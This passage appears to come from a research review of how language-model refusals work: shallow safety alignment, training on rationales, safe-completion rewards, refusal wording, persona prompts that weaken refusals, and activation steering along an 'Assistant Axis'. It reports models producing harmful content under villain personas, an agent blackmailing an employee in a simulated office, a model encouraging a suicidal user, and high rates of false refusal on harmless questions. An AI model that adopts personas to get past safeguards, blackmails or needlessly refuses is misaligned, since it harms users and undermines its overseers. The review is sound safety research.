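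Gemma 2B's refusals generally begin with "I", so R contains only that token for the Gemma models. For Qwen, R contains two tokens, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Suppose Qwen gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 after a harmful request. P_refusal is then 0.9 and the metric is 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 after a harmless request, the metric is −3.5. A metric above zero means the model is more likely than not to begin its response with a token in R.

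The metric predicts refusal, but it doesn't show whether the phrase causes safe behavior, since the model might have withheld the dangerous content anyway. The phrase is a cause if adding or removing it changes whether the rest of the reply is safe.

In single examples, Arditi and colleagues showed that a model can still produce the language of refusal after losing most of the behavior. They changed the weights of Llama 3 8B so that it could no longer use its refusal direction, which made it comply with harmful requests. The altered model still said "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to, so the change had not simply blocked the words. It also named the same three of five sample requests as before as ones it should reject, although its reasons made little sense.

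### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

The opening words can still affect what follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2-Chat 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then had the base models continue from such openings. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

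| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

The requests and the weights were the same throughout, so the openings caused the improvement. Base models have evidently learned that compliance seldom follows such openings. But every opening was in the first person, and an impersonal one, such as "That would be dangerous", might have worked just as well.

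Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training can take a shortcut. It can make a model safe in ordinary use just by making refusal openings more likely, and leave the rest of its predictions almost unchanged. To see whether real chat models had done this, they compared each one with its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities:

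D = Σᵥ p_chat(v) log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply can start in only two ways, refusing or complying. If the chat model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.0. If the probabilities at a later token are 0.65 for the chat model and 0.60 for the base model, it is about 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

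They attribute it to the training data. People who write model answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings, so training never penalizes what would follow them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same pattern, in which the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens. Roughly, this happens because the next-token loss pushes up the right token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 but gives "request" 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the first token gets a push of 0.95 and the later one only 0.05.

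How far into a harmful answer a model can still refuse depends on its training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 256 examples, about half of which had a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 57% of the time and the retrained model 4.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that re-inserting the assistant header at this stage can also bring refusals back. The refusals Qi and colleagues added were still in the first person. One example breaks off a list of steps with "I cannot fulfill your request", which no human author would naturally write. The experiment therefore changed where refusals appear, but didn't test whether safety depends on their first-person wording.

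Protecting the opening tokens of a response also helps a model stay safe during later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions, with a much stronger penalty on the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) similarly identifies the tokens where a chat model differs most from its base model and protects them during fine-tuning. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that both attacks and defenses can use this reliance on a few tokens.

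Other work suggests that safety training can be more or less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Even between tokens 20 and 100, well past the opening, baseline training lowered it by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Training in stages lowered it by 9.0, which makes a typical token about 8,000 times less likely.

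The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) first writes an assessment of the request and then a decision, which determines the response. Training changed the model's predictions most around the decision, not at the first few tokens. A safety decision can evidently come early without being worded as "I cannot".

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

The best evidence on wording comes from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each response in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains why the request is dangerous or wrong. They then fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, with the safety responses containing only the statement, only the rationale, or both.

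When the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only on rationales was asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for any problem with the home. It gave no instructions but never said "I can't". When asked how to blow up a balloon, it explained how. The version trained on both refusal statements and rationales refused both requests.

The table shows true refusals on a set of harmful requests called MaliciousInstruct, and false refusals on two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Evasive answers to the harmless questions count as refusals.

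| Model | True refusals: statement / rationale / both | False refusals: statement / rationale / both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% / 94% / 98% | 54% / 35% / 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% / 94% / 100% | 45% / 24% / 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 97% / 97% | 46% / 32% / 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% / 97% / 98% | 58% / 29% / 53% |

Training on the rationale alone, without the refusal statement, lowered false refusals by 20 to 25 percentage points and true refusals by at most 6, compared with training on both. The scoring may explain part of the small drop in true refusals. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rationale-only models refused at least 97% of harmful requests. On four harder tests, which included disguised requests, they complied slightly less often on average than the models trained on both parts.

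These models could withhold dangerous content without announcing a refusal, so saying "I can't" is not necessary for safety. But Kim and Kim changed only what the models said, and the models still answered the user as an assistant would.

The first person may not be what made the refusal statements harmful to judgment either. Kim and Kim trained further versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all of them with the rationale included. Their false refusal rates were:

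- 60% with a standard refusal statement at the beginning
- 55% with "Thank you for asking!" at the beginning and no refusal statement
- 45% with fifteen differently worded refusal statements
- 44% with the refusal statement at the end
- 35% with the rationale alone

"Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the standard statement, even though it contains neither a refusal nor the word "I". The varied statements did less damage, although all of Kim and Kim's examples of them contain "I". A fixed opening therefore seems to matter more than the first person. If every response to a harmful request starts the same way, a model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains a word like "kill", regardless of what the request means.

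Two other measurements support this explanation. Kim and Kim computed the entropy of the first token, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates. On harmful requests, it was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 for the rationale-only model. An entropy of 1.11 is equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens, so a refusal metric based on one or two openings would work poorly for the rationale-only model.

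They also added the refusal statement only where the training request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or above when they paired the statement with any of the four other words they tested. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when they paired the statement with "money", but also fell to 42% when they paired it with any of the other words.

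The advantage of rationales does not come from their length. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, and false refusals were still well below those of the statement-only models.

The effect even appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B five sample exchanges, two of them about safety. The model wrongly refused 41% of the harmless questions when the safety samples had both parts and 17% when they had only rationales. It refused at least 94% of harmful requests either way. One explanation, from the character account, is that a stock apology suggests a timid assistant and a specific reason suggests a thoughtful one. The base model may also just be copying the pattern of the samples.

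No condition changed the grammatical person alone, so the separate effect of the first person is unknown. An experiment could test it by training one model on sentences like "I can't explain this because it could kill someone" and another on sentences like "An explanation of this could kill someone", with the same variety, position and length.

### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI has moved away from refusal-centered training for a different reason. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent from the request, which makes it sensitive to phrasing. OpenAI's o3 refused one version of a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but fully answered a more neutrally worded request for the same information.

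Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply itself. One reward model scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns it a reward of 0. If a curt refusal and a safe general overview both score 1 for safety, the refusal earns 0.2 with a helpfulness score of 0.2, and the overview earns 0.7 with a score of 0.7. A refusal can earn a high reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative. Before this stage, fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between answering directly, giving only safe general information, and refusing with a redirection.

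Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one when the intent of a prompt was unclear, and about as safe when it was benign or malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That scale gives a plain refusal the lowest score, so a model trained to offer alternatives was bound to do well on it.

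People who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy gave similar judgments. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a larger advantage over o3, with 90% of its replies rated safe compared with 85% of o3's, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

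GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Safe-completion training shows that safety can improve when the reward no longer depends on a refusal. It does not test whether first-person wording matters, because the method does not discourage that wording. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question still began with "Sorry" and "I can't help", then moved on to standards, professional advice and safer kinds of assistance.

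### How the wording of refusals has changed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied the language of refusals in sixteen models. They sent each model 200 harmful requests and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. The first column below is the share of classified replies that did not carry out the request. The other columns are shares of those noncompliant replies.

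| Model | Did not comply | Explicit refusal | Apology | No reason given | Mentions its role or being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 90% | 94% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 98% | 40% | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 88% | 98% | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 80% | 40% | 1% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 96% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 95% | 4% | 5% | 68% |

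Refusals from newer OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never include an apology. Of the refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason, 72% were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." GPT-5.3 nearly always gives a reason, usually that the request is harmful, illegal or wrong. It still refuses about as often as GPT-5 and more often than GPT-4o, so these models' safety did not depend on the apology.

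First-person wording has persisted in refusals more than apologies have. Across all sixteen models studied by Li and colleagues, 90% of refusals were explicit, which typically means they included a phrase such as "I can't" or "I won't", though the study did not count pronouns. For Qwen3 8B, 31% of refusals were only implied.

How often a model mentions being an AI seems to have little to do with how often it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it far more than the other models in the table but complied most often, while GPT-5.3 almost never mentioned it. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether mentioning it would change how often a given model refuses.

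Lists of refusal phrases miss unusual wordings, and they can also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 opened one refusal with "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the twelve phrases that Arditi and colleagues searched for in 2024. With such a list, refusals could seem to become less common when only their wording has changed.

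## Safety when a prompt gives the model another identity

In the experiments on refusal wording, the model always answered as an assistant. Persona-stripping means telling a chat model in a prompt that it is someone other than its usual assistant. The chat template, role tokens and weights stay the same.

Prompts that give the model another identity are common and mostly harmless. Companies give their chatbots new names, teachers set a model up as a tutor, and social scientists have models answer surveys as imaginary people. Some users also use these prompts to try to get around refusals. The prompt usually supplies a name or a job and often describes the character's traits. It may also tell the model to stay in character and never admit to being an AI.

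### Two effects in one prompt

Suppose a prompt gives a model the identity of a criminal, and the model then answers a request it would normally refuse. It may have answered because it was no longer speaking as the Assistant, in which case any other identity would also have weakened its refusals. Or it may have answered because its new character was someone who would be willing to. The prompt made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

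A neutral identity, such as a bare name with no description, can separate the two effects. Let R_A be the refusal rate for harmful requests when the model answers as the Assistant, R_N the rate under the neutral identity, and R_C the rate under the criminal one. Then

R_A − R_C = (R_A − R_N) + (R_N − R_C)

The difference in refusal rate between the Assistant and a neutral identity is the effect of losing the Assistant, and the difference between the neutral identity and a criminal is the effect of the criminal's values. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the time as the Assistant, 85% under the neutral identity and 25% as the criminal. Losing the Assistant then accounts for 10 points of the fall, and the criminal's values account for 60. If the model refuses only 35% of the time under the neutral identity, losing the Assistant accounts for 60 points and the criminal's values for 10.

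A model told only that its name is Anna may continue as an Assistant called Anna, so researchers using this control would have to check whether the model still answers as the Assistant. The prompts should also match in their other instructions, because an order never to break character discourages refusal, whoever the character is.

*PersonaHate* (2026), a study of ways to produce training examples for hate-speech detectors, compared direct requests for hateful text with requests that gave the model one of 100 personas. The personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5%, but they lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 100% to 79.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's only from 100% to 87.7%. Asking for hateful text in a persona's voice both replaces the Assistant and implies a speaker who would write such text, so either change could explain the drops. The scoring may also exaggerate them,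 because it counted the phrase "as an AI" as a sign of refusal, and a human character has no reason to use that phrase.

### Fictional characters over a hundred turns

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested personas in conversations of more than 100 turns, using seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families. The eight personas were all fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. A system message described the character and told the model to stay in that role and not reveal that it was an AI.

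Each persona had two kinds of conversation, an interview about the character's life and opinions and a series of ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a test question at each point. The questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 that contrasts dangerous questions with harmless ones in similar words, such as how to kill a neighbor and how to kill a Python script.

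At the start, models with a persona answered more of the dangerous questions than the same models without one, and they also refused more of the harmless questions. The models had become worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. If losing the Assistant identity had only made them more willing to answer, they should have refused fewer harmless questions too. Some of the mistaken refusals were in character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

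The personas were not quite as unsafe as their refusal rates suggest. When asked how to snipe a local politician, a small Gemma model answered as Michael Scott and talked about exposing the politician's failings. The reply gave no dangerous help, but the scoring recognized only explicit refusals, so it counted as an answer to a dangerous question. Other answers were worse. A larger Gemma model, speaking as Lestat, gave a real answer to a question about killing someone painfully.

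As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the dangerous questions, and their refusal rate approached that of the models without a persona. After 102 interview turns, the Gemma model playing Lestat refused a dangerous question it had answered at the start. At the same point, when asked about crack cocaine, it called itself "a safe and helpful AI assistant", despite the instruction not to reveal this. Refusals of harmless questions also rose during the interviews, though not during the practical conversations.

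Over the same period, the characters' style, knowledge and personality scores moved towards those of the model without a persona, and did so faster in the practical conversations. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one. Refusals therefore increased as the models went back to replying as the Assistant, which fits the character account. The format account explains this less well, because the role tokens were also present at the start, when the models refused less.

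The fading is harder for the character account to explain. If every reply is evidence about who is speaking, a hundred replies as Lestat should make Lestat more likely. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description until the model falls back on its defaults. In the practical conversations, an answer about shortbread may also look much like the Assistant's own, which would make it weak evidence for Lestat. But the persona also faded in the interviews, which were full of talk about the character's life. Post-training seems to pull the model back towards the Assistant more strongly than the text alone would justify.

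All eight personas in the study were vivid characters, and several were villains. Because none was neutral, the results don't show how much of the effect came from removing the Assistant identity and how much came from the character that replaced it.

### Two opposite personalities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, came closer to separating them while repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. In one, the minimal-group experiment, researchers divide people into groups for a trivial reason, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. People then tend to give more points to members of their own group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes refused to hand out the points.

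Bose ran the task without a persona, with one sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, and with one describing it as skeptical and independent. The table shows how often the model refused, out of 160 attempts in each case.

| Version of the task | No persona | Agreeable persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting groups, routine task | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painting groups, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
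| Invented groups, routine task | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The agreeable and skeptical personas both sharply reduced refusals in every version of the minimal-group task. Their values can't easily explain this, because in another experiment the agreeable persona always agreed to do a colleague a big favor and the skeptical one almost never did. But both gave the model a persona, which suggests that moving away from the default Assistant can weaken refusal by itself.

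The evidence is limited, however. It comes from one model, and dividing points between groups is not a harmful request, so many of these refusals may have been mistakes. Adding a persona may also have made the task look more like a harmless exercise. Naming the experiment seems to have had this effect for the invented groups, where refusals without a persona fell from 19.4% to 10.0%. Neither persona sentence told the model that it was no longer the Assistant, and the Assistant could also be warm or skeptical.

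Bose acknowledges that the effect could be specific to these two personas, and that testing this would require an identity without traits, such as a bare name. But a name might have more influence than expected. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that named entities in a role coincided with abrupt rather than gradual shifts towards that role in Llama 3 8B.

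### Neutral and ordinary identities

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared personas it classed as positive, neutral and negative, and found that their effects on refusals depended on the model. In Ernie, all three types reduced refusals, though neutral personas did so least. In DeepSeek, all three increased them. In Hunyuan, positive and neutral personas reduced refusals, while negative ones increased them.

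A neutral persona made Ernie and Hunyuan refuse less, but not DeepSeek. If models refused mainly because they were speaking as the Assistant, it should have made all of them refuse less. DeepSeek's extra refusals did not make it safer overall, because neutral and negative personas also made its text considerably more toxic.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) comes closest to providing a neutral control for harmful requests. Its twelve personas are eight experts, such as a writer, a mathematician and a software engineer, and a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests.

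| Model | No added persona | Average of the twelve personas | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |

The average includes the safety monitor, which raises it slightly. For Qwen, the other eleven personas averaged about (12 × 59.4 − 67.3) / 11 = 58.7%, 1.6 points below the rate with no added persona. The same calculation gives 52.3% for Llama and 85.1% for Mistral, both within a point of their rates with no added persona. On average, giving these models another role hardly changed how often they refused.

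Individual personas may have differed more than this. For example, the compliant assistant could have lowered refusals while the critic raised them. Two of the twelve personas were also assistants themselves. The expert descriptions, unlike the instructions for the fictional characters, did not tell the model to hide that it was an AI. A model might treat "mathematician" as a description of the Assistant's skills rather than as a new speaker.

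Hu and colleagues also tried leaving the system turn empty. Qwen's default system message gives its name and calls it a helpful assistant, but removing this message lowered its average refusal rate by only 0.7 points. The model evidently still responds as an assistant without the message, so this test doesn't measure its safety outside that role.

### Identities that make a model safer

The safety monitor role had its largest effect on a set of 79 prompts designed to get around refusals. Given a full description of the role, Qwen refused 56 of them (70.9%), up from 42 (53.2%). The description includes instructions to assess each request for risks and to hold firm against harmful content, so much of the gain could come from those instructions, which would work under any identity.

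The shortest version of the persona described the model only as a safety monitor and gave no instructions about what to do, but it still raised the refusal rate by 8.9 points, half as much as the full description did. The model must have inferred some of the behavior from the role. However, the increase amounts to only seven prompts, and the word "safety" is itself a strong hint about how to behave.

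In two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, by contrast, refusal rates stayed at or near zero with every persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the distillation, which used no safety data and seems to have erased the earlier safety training. They conclude that a persona can amplify only behavior that a model still has. If so, information about how a safety monitor should behave is not enough to make a model refuse. Such low rates are surprising, however, because even some base models refuse when prompted to write as an assistant. The scoring may have missed refusals that came after long reasoning.

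Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, reported larger gains from roles such as mother and school principal. Their prompt keeps the Assistant and adds the role as part of its private life. It states that the model will answer as an assistant but never against the role's values and professional conduct. With the role of mother, Qwen3 8B's share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 54.0% to 78.5%.

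Caring roles had little advantage over other respectable ones:

- Father, teacher and scientist: 78.5%
- Engineering director: 78.0%
- Auditor: 75.5%
- Military commander: 74.5%
- Legislator and arbitrator: 73.0%

Every role in the list raised the score by at least 19 points, and the roles' scores differed by no more than 5.5 points, so most of the gain must come from something the roles share. The instruction to uphold the role's standards may contribute, but it can't be enough by itself. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the roles with ethical theories, duty-based ethics reached only 65.5%, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, left the score at 54.0%. The gain seems to depend on describing a responsible person to the model, though almost any responsible person works.

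In the study, DeepSeek V3's rate of unsafe answers to another set of attack prompts fell from 81.4% to 3.6%, but only when role-based critics reviewed each answer and sent it back for revision. The role prompt alone lowered the rate to 59.0%. A plain list of safety principles lowered it slightly more, to 53.2%, though roles did better than principles on some of the other benchmarks.

A role can also affect what a model does as an agent. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 in a simulated office where it could blackmail an employee over an affair. They changed only the system prompt, giving the model the additional role of a school principal, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 11%.

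### The Assistant's identity or the active character's values

These results suggest that safety depends more on the values implied by the active identity than on whether that identity is the Assistant. A safety monitor refused more often than the default Assistant, ordinary professions refused about as often on average, and a set of characters that included several villains refused less often. The role tokens were the same throughout, so the pure format account can't explain the differences. The whole-model account could explain the small effect of ordinary professions, but not the changes with villains and safety monitors.

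Replacing the assistant identity may by itself make some models less safe. Two opposite personalities each made gpt-oss-120b refuse less often, and neutral personas did the same to Ernie and Hunyuan. Giving a model only a new name, with no personality, and then sending it harmful requests would measure this effect directly, but none of these studies did so.

These prompts also may not remove the Assistant at all, since a helpful assistant will play a part on request. A model that answers as Lestat could be the Assistant doing an impression, with its own values still influencing what it will say. That would help explain why the Assistant reappeared late in the conversations and why personas had such different effects in different models. If so, a persona prompt tests how far the Assistant will go to play a role, rather than how safe the model is without the Assistant. The replies alone can't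 show whether the speaker has really changed, because an impression would also be in the character's voice.

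## Steering a model towards and away from the Assistant

A model's activations may show whether a persona prompt has replaced the Assistant or only led the Assistant to play a part. If the Assistant corresponds to a direction in the activations, researchers can measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant. They can also steer the model along that direction without changing the prompt, chat template or weights.

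### Finding the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this direction in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model speaking as itself.

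A second model judged whether each response fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it at all. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the suitable responses, which gave a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the fully played roles:

v = a − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

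Here a is the average activation of the default Assistant and rᵢ is the vector for role i. Suppose the Assistant's average is (5, 2) and three roles have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 4) and (0, 1). The roles average (1, 2), so the axis is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). In this example, only the first dimension separates the Assistant from the average role.

The same subtraction would give a direction for any character, so it does not show that the Assistant is special. Lu and colleagues therefore also ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component ran from characters like the bard and the ghost to ones like the evaluator and the consultant. The default Assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultant's end, but at least 27% from either end on each of the next nine components. The first component and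 the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer. The main way these characters differ inside the models is therefore close to how much they resemble the Assistant.

However, the first component did not clearly separate the Assistant from other characters in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model from the same family, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction.

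It is also unclear how much of the axis is specific to the Assistant. In Qwen, the traits most associated with the Assistant's end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". The axis may largely distinguish sober, professional writing from theatrical writing. Averaging over every token of a response would pick up this difference in style, and Ye and colleagues found with their role probes that style strongly affects how a model represents the speaker.

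The direction also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a vector for the assistant character in different languages. Its cosine similarity with the English Assistant Axis averaged 0.73 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.60 for those with little. The vector was also about half as long in languages with little training text, so the assistant stood out less from other characters. If safety depends on this direction, safety should be weaker in those languages even with the same role tokens. But models also see less safety training in them, so weaker safety would not by itself support the character account.

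### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The vectors for the same role in the base and chat models had cosine similarities above 0.99, and the first components had a similarity of 0.93. This similarity is less surprising because both models processed the same responses, which the chat model had written. The result shows that the base model can distinguish the Assistant's writing from a ghost's, but not that it would write as the Assistant by default.

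Steering gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axes from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added them to the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with nothing else to indicate who was speaking. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and fewer who had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

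The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, and to gain other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This fits Askell and colleagues' early finding that a prompt describing a polite assistant made base models less harmful. But the steered base models' completions were about jobs and personality, so they don't show whether steering would make a base model refuse harmful requests.

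### Steering and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects how a chat model identifies itself, using 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Chat models usually play these roles but still identify themselves as AI. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally named the company that developed it when asked where it came from. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo, and in the role of a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

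Qwen tended to adopt a human persona, Gemma a non-human one, and Llama either about equally often. With even stronger steering, all three could shift into mystical, poetic prose. The role tokens were in place throughout, so they are not enough to keep a model speaking as the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues then tested the models with prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. They used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with only 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona.

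Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave a harmless answer to the question. For example, when Llama was told to play a violent environmental extremist, with steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

A careful assistant might redirect a user this way, but some of the other harmless replies look more like confusion. When Qwen was playing a human trafficker and was asked about finding victims, it gave bland advice on recruiting employees. The model may have misunderstood the question, and the scoring would still count such a reply as harmless.

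Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers slightly, though the strongest steering also made the output worse. The small increase is hard to interpret because the persona prompts already produced harmful answers most of the time. A more informative test would be to steer a model away from the Assistant and send it plain harmful requests, which these models normally answer less than 5% of the time. The character account predicts a clear rise in harmful answers while the output is still coherent.

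The pure format account does not easily explain why steering towards the Assistant made the models safer, since the text stayed the same. It could still explain the result if steering strengthened a trained response to the assistant header, because Lu and colleagues steered at every token position, including the header. Steering only the tokens of the reply would help to separate the two explanations.

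### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also move along the axis without steering or a persona prompt. Lu and colleagues call it persona drift when a model gradually leaves its usual persona during a conversation. They had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional support and the nature of AI.

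Coding conversations kept the models close to the Assistant, and writing conversations mostly did too. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three models moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical conversations.

Lu and colleagues also found that requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant. The model moved away when users disclosed emotional pain, asked for a distinctive authorial voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

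Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. These measurements only partly support the idea of "drift" as an accumulation of small movements. Emotional questions may simply produce emotional writing, which lies further from the Assistant on an axis that is sensitive to style. But the user's messages also become more intense as a conversation develops, so earlier turns may still have an indirect effect.

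In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an information broker involved in insider trading, and it began far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, but requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. Once it had returned to the Assistant's usual range, it refused the next harmful request, about obtaining a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that, in much longer conversations, personas faded faster when users asked for practical help.

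In other conversations, the models behaved worse as they moved away from the Assistant. Qwen first responded cautiously to a user who believed they were awakening an AI, but later called them a "pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama encouraged a simulated user who expressed suicidal thoughts. Neither user made an obviously forbidden request, so a test that counts only refusals of dangerous instructions would miss these failures.

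All three models in the study were small, open models, and none used extended reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations for drift during long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. Shortening the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset them, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did.

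Coding therefore does not always keep a model in its usual persona, at least in sessions much longer than 15 turns. However, *ContextEcho* measured drift in the models' writing, not in their activations, and a change of tone does not necessarily make a model less safe.

### Angels, demons and distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested the connection with safety more directly by putting models at many points along the axis. They combined each of the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, making 2,750 opening turns, and measured where the model's first reply fell on it. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

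Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the square of the correlations). Harmful answers very rarely followed replies close to the Assistant, while replies further away were followed by a mix of harmful and harmless answers.

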